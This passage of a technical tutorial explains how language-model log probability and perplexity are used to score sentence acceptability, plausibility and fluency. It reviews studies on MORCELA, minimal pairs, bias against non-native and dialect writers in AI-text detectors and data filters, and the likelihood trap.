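Here *p* is the log probability of the sentence, *u* is its context-free log probability, *ℓ* is its length in tokens, and *β* sets how much of the frequency correction to apply. The last term, *γ*, is a fixed bonus in nats, added before dividing by length, so it raises the scores of short sentences more than long ones. With *β* = 1 and *γ* = 0, the formula is SLOR. In the version of the invented example where the Tuvalu sentence has the higher SLOR score, a *β* of 0.77 would make the two sentences score the same.

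To estimate the two numbers, a researcher fits a linear regression that predicts the ratings:

$$\text{acceptability} \approx a\frac{p}{\ell} + b\frac{u}{\ell} + c\frac{1}{\ell} + d$$

Then *β* = -*b*/*a* and *γ* = *c*/*a*.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested the method on 1,450 example sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, which American English speakers had rated from 1 to 7. Each acceptable sentence was paired with an equally plausible unacceptable one. "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" had one of the higher ratings, and "It seems a cat to be in the tree" had one of the lower. They scored the sentences with models from two families, Pythia and OPT. The models within each family differ in size but share their training text. They fitted the regression on four fifths of the data and measured the correlation on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth.

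MORCELA had a higher correlation with the ratings than SLOR for every model. The largest gain was 0.17, for the two biggest Pythia models, which brought their correlations from roughly 0.49 to 0.66. Two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, so much of the variation in the ratings remained unexplained. The table gives the fitted values for some of the judges:

| Judge | *β* (frequency) | *γ* (length) | Correlation with ratings |
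|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.89 | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.83 | 9.8 | 0.57 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.70 | 11.6 | 0.65 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.65 | 11.6 | 0.66 |
| OPT, 125 million | 0.74 | 13.4 | 0.61 |
| OPT, 30 billion | 0.61 | 14.2 | 0.65 |

Every *β* is below 1, so SLOR overcorrects for frequency with all of these judges. The larger models need less correction, but even the largest need well over half of what SLOR applies. Every *γ* is positive, so dividing by length also overcorrects. In the Pythia family, *γ* rises with size up to about a billion parameters and then levels off.

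Most of the improvement came from the length term. For the largest Pythia model, adding *γ* alone to SLOR gave about three quarters of the reduction in squared error that came from both changes together, while freeing *β* alone gave about 4%. On these sentences, SLOR's treatment of length was therefore a bigger problem than its frequency correction, which is its distinctive feature.

Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the falling *β* to the larger models' ability to predict rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but not in a chemistry article, so a model that uses the article well will not give the name a very low probability. To check this, they scored about 100 million tokens of held-out text with each Pythia model and measured how steeply a token's log probability in context fell as its overall frequency decreased. The slope was generally flatter for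 the models with a lower *β*, which is consistent with this explanation.

The fitted values transfer less well than the method to other kinds of text and other judges. They come from 1,450 short English sentences written by linguists, a sample small enough that more data could change the exact values. Someone scoring chat messages with a newer judge would need ratings of chat messages to fit new values. Without ratings, SLOR is still usable, but it would be sensible to check whether the conclusion holds with a *β* of 0.6 and a positive *γ*.

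### Why matched pairs work

Linguists mostly avoid these corrections by comparing minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that are almost the same. "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" match in length and in most of their words, so the difference in probability should come from the verb ending.

Hu and colleagues give this practice a mathematical justification. They assume that a writer starts with a message *m* and expresses it either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with at least one error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over every message it might express:

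$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Each message is assumed to have exactly one grammatical form, and errors are assumed to be rare and about equally likely whatever the message. For a grammatical sentence *s* and an ungrammatical version *s′* with one error, the sum then simplifies to

$$\ln P(s) \approx \ln P(m) \qquad\qquad \ln P(s') \approx \ln P(m) + \ln \varepsilon + \text{constant}$$

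where *ε* is the small probability of an error. The probability of the message is in both expressions, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the cost of the error. If the two sentences express different messages, nothing cancels. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but a judge may still prefer it to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because its message is so much more common.

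The assumption that each message has only one grammatical form still allows for paraphrases, because a message in this theory includes the choice of wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are therefore two different messages. Since a message includes style as well as meaning, a low message probability doesn't show that an event is implausible.

The theory makes three predictions, which Hu and colleagues tested on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The first is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. They found this correlation, and it was lower for pairs with less similar meanings. This is fairly weak evidence for the theory, because almost any theory would predict similar probabilities for sentences that share most of their words.

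The second prediction is that if subtraction isolates the effect of the error, a larger difference in log probability will go with a larger difference in human acceptability ratings. This held in both languages. In English, the relationship was also weaker for pairs with less similar meanings, as predicted. The Chinese data, with only 213 pairs, showed no clear trend like this.

The third prediction is that a single score should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not in pairs, because their messages vary widely in probability. The researchers tested this by pooling the sentences of five English collections and computing the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter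 Llama model as judges, none of five scores had an AUC above 0.75. MeanLP and SLOR did best. On minimal pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

Accuracy on pairs is like AUC, except that it compares each grammatical sentence only with its own partner. The gap between 0.75 and 80% may look small because 0.75 is the best result of several scores. The effect of pairing is easier to see when the sentences and the score stay the same. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for Dutch minimal pairs, using average log probability under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy was 84% within pairs, and AUC was 0.62 when the sentences were pooled.

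Researchers disagree about what the poor separation means. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people in an important way. They say that if probability reflected grammar, a threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold could exist for total log probability, even in a model with perfect grammar. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, and their probability shrinks as they get longer, so infinitely many of them are less probable than any given ungrammatical string.

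The reply shows that poor separation is compatible with knowledge of grammar, but it does not prove that a model has that knowledge. Wang, Qiu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the models' internal activations. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple linear classifier on a model's activations to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in established English test sets better than log probability did, but it did worse than log probability on pairs that differed only in plausibility. Both results suggest that the models hold information about grammar that their sentence probabilities mix with other things. Using that information requires access to the activations, not just the output probabilities.

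### Length and word order within pairs

Minimal pairs match in length only approximately, because an ungrammatical form may split into more or fewer tokens than the correct one. Even so, total log probability was more accurate than the length-normalized scores MeanLP and PenLP for every model tested in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested six models on 67,000 English pairs and six on 16,000 Chinese pairs. MeanLP was less accurate than total log probability by two to three percentage points in English and nine to eleven in Chinese.

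A likely reason is that an error can add an easily predicted token, which raises the total surprisal but lowers the average. MeanLP is then higher for the ungrammatical version.

Total log probability also has a length bias. Ide and colleagues measured it in a variant of the test in which each sentence followed a statement that the next sentence was grammatically acceptable. (This addition alone raised the base Llama-3 model's accuracy on the English pairs from 79.6% to 84.4%.) Total log probability was less accurate when the acceptable sentence was longer than the unacceptable one, and PenLP was less accurate when it was shorter. Researchers can check for these biases by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the acceptable sentence is longer, shorter or the same length in tokens.

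Some pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Word frequencies are identical in both sentences, so they cannot help a judge choose between them. The two best methods in the study, one of which asked the model a yes-or-no question, averaged 71.6% accuracy on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People scored 83.1% and 89.7%. Ide and colleagues suspect that the models are not sensitive enough to word order. Differences in word frequency may also make some of the other pairs easier than they should be, in which case accuracy on a whole benchmark would overstate how well a judge detects grammatical errors.

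### Log probability as a measure of plausibility

In a study of plausibility, both sentences are grammatical and the message is what should differ. Kauf and colleagues compared log probabilities with direct questions as ways of measuring it. They used three models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each in a base version and in an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests. The table shows how often each model gave the plausible sentence of a pair the higher total log probability, next to how often people's average ratings favoured it:

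| Implausible sentence | Mistral, base / tuned | Falcon, base / tuned | MPT, base / tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 95% / 93% | 97% / 94% | 93% / 93% | 100% |
| Unlikely object ("The actor won the battle") | 91% / 93% | 92% / 91% | 93% / 93% | 99% |
| Unlikely roles ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 82% / 73% | 79% / 74% | 71% / 71% | 95% |

The pairs with swapped roles are the strictest test. Both sentences in a pair use the same words and describe possible events (a boy could tutor a nanny), so correct scoring depends on which event is more usual. The models scored well above chance (50%) but clearly below people. Instruction tuning never helped on these pairs, and it made Mistral significantly worse. Much of the loss from tuning was in active sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy", with less in their passive versions. Since the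 active and passive versions mean the same thing, the scores must also depend on the form of the sentence.

The direct questions gave much less consistent results. The researchers tried four prompts, which asked a model to choose the more plausible sentence, to rate one from 1 to 7, or to answer yes or no. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four. On the role-swap pairs, the tuned Mistral model chose correctly 84% of the time with one prompt but only 50% with another, compared with 73% when scored by its log probabilities.

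These results support log probability as the safer choice for models of that size and period, but not as a general rule. Ide and colleagues tested larger models on the English grammar pairs and found that the probability of answering "Yes" to a question about acceptability usually worked better than the sentence's log probability. Most of the models in the experiment that Lappin reviews also matched human acceptability ratings better when prompted. Judging grammar is a different task from judging plausibility, but model size and training probably also explain part of the disagreement.

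Kauf and colleagues also tested whether log probabilities respond to context. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd on its own, but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". A model that is sensitive to context should give it a higher probability after that sentence than after "Anna was definitely a very cute child". The researchers made this comparison for 100 items, using the log probability of either the critical word ("beak") or the whole sentence.

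The models' scores for the critical word favoured the right context in 90% to 99% of items, but their scores for the whole sentence did so in only 76% to 84%. The later words caused the difference. Once "beak" has appeared, "and a bright yellow tail" is easy to predict whatever came before, and some models gave those words an even higher probability after the wrong context than after the right one. If "beak" has 5 nats more surprisal in the wrong context and the later words together have 4 nats less, the surprisal of the whole sentence differs by only 1 nat.

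Comparing the canary sentence only with no context would have missed this. The models gave the odd sentence a higher probability after the canary sentence than with no context in 92% to 100% of items, but any earlier sentence about a girl might have produced some of that increase. To control for this, a study of plausibility in context should include a second context that doesn't explain the oddity.

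### Choosing a comparison

| Sentences to compare | Suitable score | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a sentence with the same message, one with a grammatical error | Total log probability | Whether the judge is sensitive to that error |
| Sentences of different lengths with similarly common words | MeanLP or PenLP | A rough order of acceptability |
| Sentences with different words and lengths | SLOR, or MORCELA if ratings of similar sentences are available | A rough order of acceptability, with less influence from rare words |
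| Two grammatical sentences with the same words in different roles | Total log probability | Which event the judge treats as more plausible |
| The same sentence after two different contexts | Log probability of the critical word | Which context makes the word more expected |

None of these scores has a fixed value above which a sentence is acceptable. Results from paired comparisons apply only within each pair, because a model that assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in each of two pairs can still assign a higher probability to the incorrect sentence of one pair than to the correct sentence of the other.

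SLOR and MORCELA correct only for the frequency of single tokens. "She is after eating her dinner" is ordinary Irish English for "She has just eaten her dinner". All its words are common, so subtracting their frequencies does little to correct the score from a model trained on few examples of the construction.

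## How the judge's training text favours some writers and varieties

A judge gives low surprisal to the varieties, registers, languages and periods that are common in its training text, so two people who write equally well can get different scores. This bias can affect whole texts as well as single sentences such as the Irish English "She is after eating her dinner".

Data filters discard text with high perplexity, so they are more likely to discard the work of a writer whose variety is unfamiliar to the judge. Machine-text detectors flag text with low perplexity, so they are more likely to flag a writer who keeps to common words and phrases.

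### The cost of writing in a rare variety

In theory, rarity alone should matter little in a long text. Suppose that a share *π* of the training documents are in some variety B, and that the judge has learned B perfectly. Its probability for a text *s* is then at least *π* times the probability *P<sub>B</sub>(s)* that a judge trained only on B would give:

$$P(s) \ge \pi\,P_B(s) \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\ln P(s) \le -\ln P_B(s) + \ln\frac{1}{\pi}$$

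The general judge's total surprisal exceeds the specialised judge's by at most ln(1/*π*), however long the text is. Once the first few tokens have identified the variety, the general judge predicts as well as the specialised one.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to search twelve open collections of training text for African American Language, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak. In one collection, RedPajama, it made up 0.007% of the documents. For a perfect judge, a share that small would add at most 9.6 nats to the total surprisal of a text in the variety. That maximum would raise perplexity by 2% on a 500-token web page (0.02 nats per token) and by about 60% on a 20-token social media post (0.48 nats per token).

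Real judges do worse than this because they learn a rare variety from few examples, and the extra surprisal continues through the whole text. Those examples can also be misleading. Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language to read documents that the classifier had picked from C4, another large collection of web text. The speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the documents. Of the texts they read from the filtered version of C4 that had such features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company social media accounts imitating the variety. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked from the filtered version shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. A judge trained on this material would learn lyrics and imitations along with ordinary writing and speech.

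Seo and colleagues tested the effect of a variety's share directly by mixing Turkish text into an English collection. They then counted how many Turkish documents were outliers, meaning that they were among the 10% of all documents with the highest or lowest average token frequency. With one part Turkish to a hundred parts English, 50% of the Turkish documents were outliers. With twenty parts Turkish, 20% were, and with equal amounts, 13%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Average token frequency ignores context, so it is related to perplexity but not the same, and on a mostly English collection the two measures agreed on about half of their outliers. The experiment still shows that text can stop being an outlier merely because the collection contains more text in the same language.

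### Register, memorised text and new words

Differences between registers can be larger than differences between groups of writers. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, scored several kinds of Czech text with the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. They also had GPT-4o write texts of the same kinds. The table gives the average surprisal in nats per token, which they call entropy:

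| Kind of Czech text | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 1.67 |
| Online news | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| Czech National Corpus (mostly newspapers and magazines, with some books) | 3.30 | 2.14 |

Human-written Wikipedia articles scored 0.9 nats lower than the texts in the national corpus, so their perplexity was about 2.5 times lower. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that Llama's training text included Wikipedia and online news. Another possible reason is that encyclopaedia articles are formulaic, as are abstracts of university theses from 2020 and 2021, which scored even lower, at 2.34. Scoring Wikipedia articles written after the judge was trained would help separate the two explanations, since its training text can't have included them.

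Memorisation is the extreme case of familiarity. The training text may contain many copies of a famous speech or a standard software licence, and a judge trained on enough of them can predict each next word almost with certainty. If it gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. An unpublished speech of the same quality might score 15 or 20. A detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing would mislabel the famous speech. Some data filters would also discard it, because they remove documents with very low perplexity as well as those with very high perplexity.

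New words have the opposite effect under an old judge. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its training text can't contain the name "COVID-19", which the World Health Organization introduced in February 2020. The first mention in an article adds the most surprisal, because the judge can copy later ones from the context. If that first mention adds 12 nats, the perplexity of a 300-token article rises by only 4%, but that of a ten-token headline more than triples. The rare-token fraction also rises, by one token in ten for the headline. An old judge is therefore a poor choice for comparing short texts from different years.

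For longer texts, a few years may make little difference. In the Czech study, thesis abstracts from 2023 to 2025 had an average surprisal of 2.33, almost the same as the 2.34 for abstracts from 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.2 came out in September 2024, so some of the later abstracts were certainly not in its training data. However, some of the later students probably wrote with a chatbot's help, which would lower the surprisal and could hide an increase from new vocabulary.

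### Non-native writers and machine-text detectors

The best-known evidence that detectors disadvantage a group of writers concerns learners of English. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

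The two sets of essays differ in more than the writers' native language. Eighth-graders are about 13 years old, and they were not writing for a language exam. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the essays themselves. The researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and to simplify the word choices in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them:

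| Essays | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Perplexity after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, with more native-like word choices | 61% | 12% | Higher |
| American, with simpler word choices | 5% | 57% | Lower |

The edits should have left each essay's topic and argument much the same, so they are good evidence that wording affected the detectors' output. They don't prove that vocabulary alone was responsible, because ChatGPT may also have changed the grammar and sentence structure. Perversely, the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT had rewritten parts of them.

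Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern among professional writers in the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), even after controlling for the papers' review ratings (p = 0.033). With that many papers, these p-values suggest a small difference. An author's country is also only a rough guide to their native language.

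Later work repeated the finding for student essays. A systematic review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, gives median false-positive rates from six experimental studies of 55.7% for non-native writers of English and 3.2% for native writers. But most of the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested were built on GPT-2, and their learners were all writing in English. Al Ali and colleagues changed both the judge and the language. They scored the Czech essays of 450 learners who had studied the language for at least two years, and compared them with 450 essays of similar length by native schoolchildren. They also scored the English essays from the 2023 study with the same judge:

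| Essays | Number | Average surprisal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, non-native writers | 450 | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Czech, native schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| Czech, proficient non-native writers | 29 | 2.97 | 0.36 |
| Czech, native writers aged 16 to 18 | 29 | 2.85 | 0.22 |
| English, TOEFL | 91 | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| English, American eighth-graders | 88 | 2.99 | 0.44 |

In Czech, the non-native essays had the higher surprisal. The older result still held in English under the new judge, so the change of judge can't explain the reversal in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues' explanation is that learners' limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while their grammatical errors raise it. Czech has many more word endings than English, so learners have more chances to make errors. This explanation fits the lower surprisal of the proficient learners, who make fewer mistakes.

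The language may not be the whole explanation, though. Many of the 450 Czech essays contained frequent errors, and the TOEFL essays may have come from better students. The proficient learners of Czech would be the fairest comparison, but there are only 29, and their difference from native writers was not statistically significant. Most of these learners also spoke another Slavic language, which is a much easier starting point for Czech than Chinese is for English.

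The means and standard deviations make it possible to estimate what a detector and a filter would do with these essays. Suppose that the detector flags any essay below the lowest 5% of native essays in the same language, and that the filter discards any essay above the highest 5%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, as they roughly do in the Czech training data, the results for the non-native writers are:

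| Non-native essays | Flagged by the detector | Discarded by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| English (TOEFL) | 27% | 0.1% |
| Czech (all 450) | 3% | 18% |

The same judge would lead to false accusations against the learners of English and to the loss of essays by the learners of Czech.

Modern detectors may depend less on perplexity. Al Ali and colleagues tested a commercial detector, Plagramme, on up to 100 essays from each set. It flagged 2% of the non-native Czech essays and 1% of the native ones. In English, it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is lower than the 2023 average of 61%, but the gap between the two English sets is still large. Within those sets, the detector's output barely correlated with surprisal, so something other than perplexity must account for the false positives.

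One of the detectors the researchers trained themselves also seemed at first to disadvantage non-native writers, flagging 48% of the Czech essays by non-native writers and 28% of those by native schoolchildren. The difference arose because the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different code, and the detector had apparently learned to associate rare characters with human authors. When the researchers replaced the non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones, the detector flagged 58% of the native essays.

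### Editing the same manuscript

Comparing two versions of one manuscript removes many differences between writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, most of them academic papers or application essays, along with the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. They ran 13 detectors on both versions. The table shows false-positive rates for some of these detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use:

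| Detector | Basis | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average log probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-rank | Average log rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Shape of the probabilities around the text | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

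The rates near 100% say little about non-native writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting this cut-off for each detector. If a detector flags practically every document, the cut-off is in the wrong place. There was also no comparison group of native writers, who might have had the same rates. (One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.)

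The change in score between the two versions is more informative. Editing moved the scores of the detectors based on token probabilities towards "machine-written", and heavier editing moved them further (rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.34). Editing moved MAGE's scores the other way. MAGE's false-positive rate fell by 9 percentage points according to one of the paper's tables and 13 according to another. Overall, the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes.

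Edits towards native English raised perplexity in the study by Liang and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices. The professional editors here also corrected grammar and punctuation, and in a sample of 6,000 documents their edits barely changed the variety of the vocabulary. Removing errors makes a text more predictable, while adding unusual words makes it less so, as Al Ali and colleagues also describe in learners' essays. Editing a text towards native English can therefore raise or lower its perplexity.

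A group can also have more false positives without having lower perplexity. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested about 60,000 Reddit posts with a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people as AI-generated, and 1.5% of posts from general forums. Perplexity was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums, so lower perplexity can't explain the gap. The groups are only approximate, because anyone can post in either kind of forum.

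### What perplexity filters discard

Developers of language models filter web pages whose authors are mostly unknown. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to learn who was behind them, then tested which sites would lose pages under ten filters. Two of the filters used Wikipedia as the standard for good text. One was a perplexity filter, whose judge was a simple model trained on Wikipedia to predict each word from the previous four. The other was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia from ordinary web pages.

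| Filter | Topics that lost most when the worst 10% of pages went | Topics that kept most when only the best 10% stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | Fashion (24%), online shops (23%), equipment (21%) | Law (24%), university research (20%), religion (19%) |
| Wikipedia classifier | Cleaning services (22%), homes (20%), insurance (16%) | University research (26%), film (25%), music (21%) |

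Although both filters were trained on Wikipedia, their rankings of 50 topics correlated at only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to that of a program for recognising English, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers read some of the pages with low English scores and found lists of product names and specifications. A model trained on encyclopaedia prose would predict such lists poorly, even if they contained no mistakes. The filter's results also varied by occupation. It discarded 17% of jewellery designers' pages and kept 30% of law clerks' pages under the strictest setting.

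Computer code is another kind of text that a judge trained mainly on prose may find unusual. Seo and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on Dolma, a collection in which 13% of the text is code. They trained a small judge on part of the collection and discarded the half of the documents with the most extreme perplexities, both high and low. They then trained new models with 1.5 billion parameters on what was left. Compared with training on unfiltered text, the filter raised the score on common-sense tasks from 0.4 to 11.9, but lowered it on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm or doing arithmetic, from 13.2 to 7.9. (A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.)

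They suspect that the filter removed much of the code and mathematics. Test scores are indirect evidence for this, but a second experiment supports it. When they repeated the procedure on a collection of mostly code, with a judge trained on it, the filter raised the large model's symbolic score from 9.5 to 11.2 and lowered a smaller model's from 10.2 to 9.8. The large loss on Dolma therefore seems to have come from code being in the minority there, rather than from perplexity filters being unable to handle code.

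### What other filters discard

For African American Language, most of the evidence is about filters that don't use perplexity. Deas and colleagues compared how 16 filters scored web pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English, the variety found in most newspapers and on Wikipedia. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to discard the African American Language pages. Only one of the 16 used perplexity, so the count mainly reflects how classifiers and prompted language models treat the variety. Some of the difference may also be due to length or genre instead of dialect, because the African American Language pages averaged 510 words or tokens, compared with 785 for the White Mainstream English pages, and many were probably lyrics.

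Among texts in African American Language, eleven of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than lyrics or social media posts. Such transcripts are scarce on the web, so this preference adds little of the variety to training collections. Strict filtering could also make future judges worse by leaving them far fewer examples from which to learn the variety. African American Language appeared in 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection that keeps only educational pages, compared with 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2.

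Classifiers can also make mistakes. Seo and colleagues examined a popular one whose examples of good text were mostly questions and answers, and whose examples of bad text came from the general web. It gave some well-written news reports a 0% probability of being good and some meaningless strings 100%. The researchers suspect it had learned to recognise the question-and-answer format. A perplexity filter might well have kept the news reports, since news is common in training text.

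Unfamiliar language can nevertheless affect a classifier built on a pretrained language model. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, machine-translated English tweets into Basque and Maori, which the underlying model hardly knew. Tweets that were harder for the model to predict were then somewhat more likely to count as hate speech, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.22, compared with 0.03 in English. (This model fills in hidden words, so the study used a substitute for ordinary perplexity.)

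### Comparing writers fairly

The most useful control is a baseline of human writing from the same group and genre. A researcher can then report how many standard deviations a text lies from the baseline's mean, instead of its raw score. In the study by Al Ali and colleagues, an English essay with an average surprisal of 2.3 would be 1.6 standard deviations below the mean for American eighth-graders but only 0.5 below the mean for TOEFL writers, so the score would be unremarkable if a learner wrote the essay. The baseline should date from before chatbots, because machine-written texts would lower its mean surprisal.

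Using such a baseline in a detector can let some machine-written essays through. The cut-off that flags 5% of American essays is about 2.27 nats, while the one that flags 5% of TOEFL essays is about 1.86. The first would catch a machine-written essay that scores 2.0, but the second would miss it. The teacher also has to know which group the writer belongs to, because otherwise a low score is only weak evidence that a machine wrote the essay.

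The baseline should match the texts in other ways too. Chambers and Kelley repeated their analysis after cutting every post to exactly 300 words, because posts in the autism forums were shorter on average. The estimated odds of a false positive for those posts went from 25% higher to 50% higher. They also used only one post per author, so that a few prolific writers could not determine the result. The non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays are a reason to standardise formatting before scoring.

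A judge trained on the variety is a more direct remedy, but it needs enough suitable text. Where little exists, a researcher can continue training a general judge on the variety. It helps to have native speakers check a sample of the training text first, because many web pages with features of African American Language turned out to be imitations. The texts to be scored must stay out of the training data, or the judge may memorise them. A simpler measure is to leave the first tokens out of the score, as Al Ali and colleagues did with the first 50. The judge can then use those tokens to identify the variety before scoring starts, but this can't make up for inadequate training on it.

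Scores from a specialised judge are not directly comparable with those from a general one. For example, essays in Irish English might have a perplexity of 25 under a judge trained on Irish English, while American essays have 18 under one trained on American English. The Irish essays may be less fluent, or their judge may have had less training text. Each judge can rank texts within its own variety, but the difference between the two scores doesn't show which group writes better.

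Comparisons are safest within one group and one genre. Al Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o's texts had lower average surprisal than human texts in all three Czech genres for which they had both. But a cut-off based on one genre can fail in another. For the national corpus, the midpoint between the human and machine averages is 2.72 nats. Using that cut-off on Wikipedia, where human articles average 2.40 nats with a standard deviation of 0.30, would mislabel about 86% of the human articles as machine-written.

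## Why the least surprising text is not the best text

When the perplexity of garbled text falls towards that of ordinary writing, the text usually becomes more readable. Below that level, a fall often means that the text has become repetitive or dull. Tables of results often print a downward arrow next to perplexity to show that lower is better, but a researcher who uses perplexity as a sign of fluency needs a target value instead. The obvious candidate is the perplexity of comparable human writing.

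### The likelihood trap

Machine translation programs have traditionally searched for the most probable output, assuming that more probable text is better. By 2020 researchers knew that searching harder could make translations worse. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality varies with probability over the whole range of probabilities. They gave GPT-2 large the first 20 words of news articles and had it continue each for exactly 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations with very different log probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

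Average ratings rose with log probability up to a total of -58.09 and fell after that. Over 30 tokens, this turning point corresponds to an average surprisal of 1.94 nats, or a perplexity of about 7. Zhang and colleagues call the fall beyond it the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu, which breaks off at "you can still get a live":

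| Continuation | Total log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| "answer from a female administratoria llallushoss", then more nonsense | -229 | about 2,100 |
| "message or call on line, so I suppose they are just using that", and so on | -86 | 18 |
| "link to a phone number here", then the complaint again, word for word | -23 | 2.2 |

The last continuation scores so well because the judge can copy it from the context, as in the earlier experiments on repeated spans.

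The exact turning point is uncertain. The published curve has only 20 points, each the average of five continuations. In a related test, raters choosing the better of two continuations agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The turning point also doesn't suit every prompt. For one prompt, 99.5% of GPT-2's random samples were less probable than the turning point, but for others nearly half were more probable, so a fixed cut-off would discard a lot of ordinary text.

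Zhang and colleagues built a generator that favoured probable continuations but avoided the trap by rejecting any beyond the turning point. Raters liked its output less than that of the standard sampling methods, which suggests that log probability is not a good guide to quality even below that point. In another test, raters compared pairs of continuations with the same total log probability. They preferred those that GPT-2 had produced at a temperature of 0.7, which favours probable tokens at each step, to those from plain random sampling. Two texts with the same score can therefore differ in quality.

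### Why a typical sample is not the most probable one

The most probable text can be unlike ordinary text, as a biased coin illustrates. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. But a typical sequence has about 60 heads, so anyone who saw 100 in a row would suspect a coin with a stronger bias.

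| Sequence | Probability of that exact sequence | Average surprisal (nats per toss) | Perplexity | Number of such sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10<sup>-23</sup> | 0.51 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 60 heads and 40 tails, in one particular order | 5.9 × 10<sup>-30</sup> | 0.67 | 1.96 | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 100 tails | 1.6 × 10<sup>-40</sup> | 0.92 | 2.50 | 1 |

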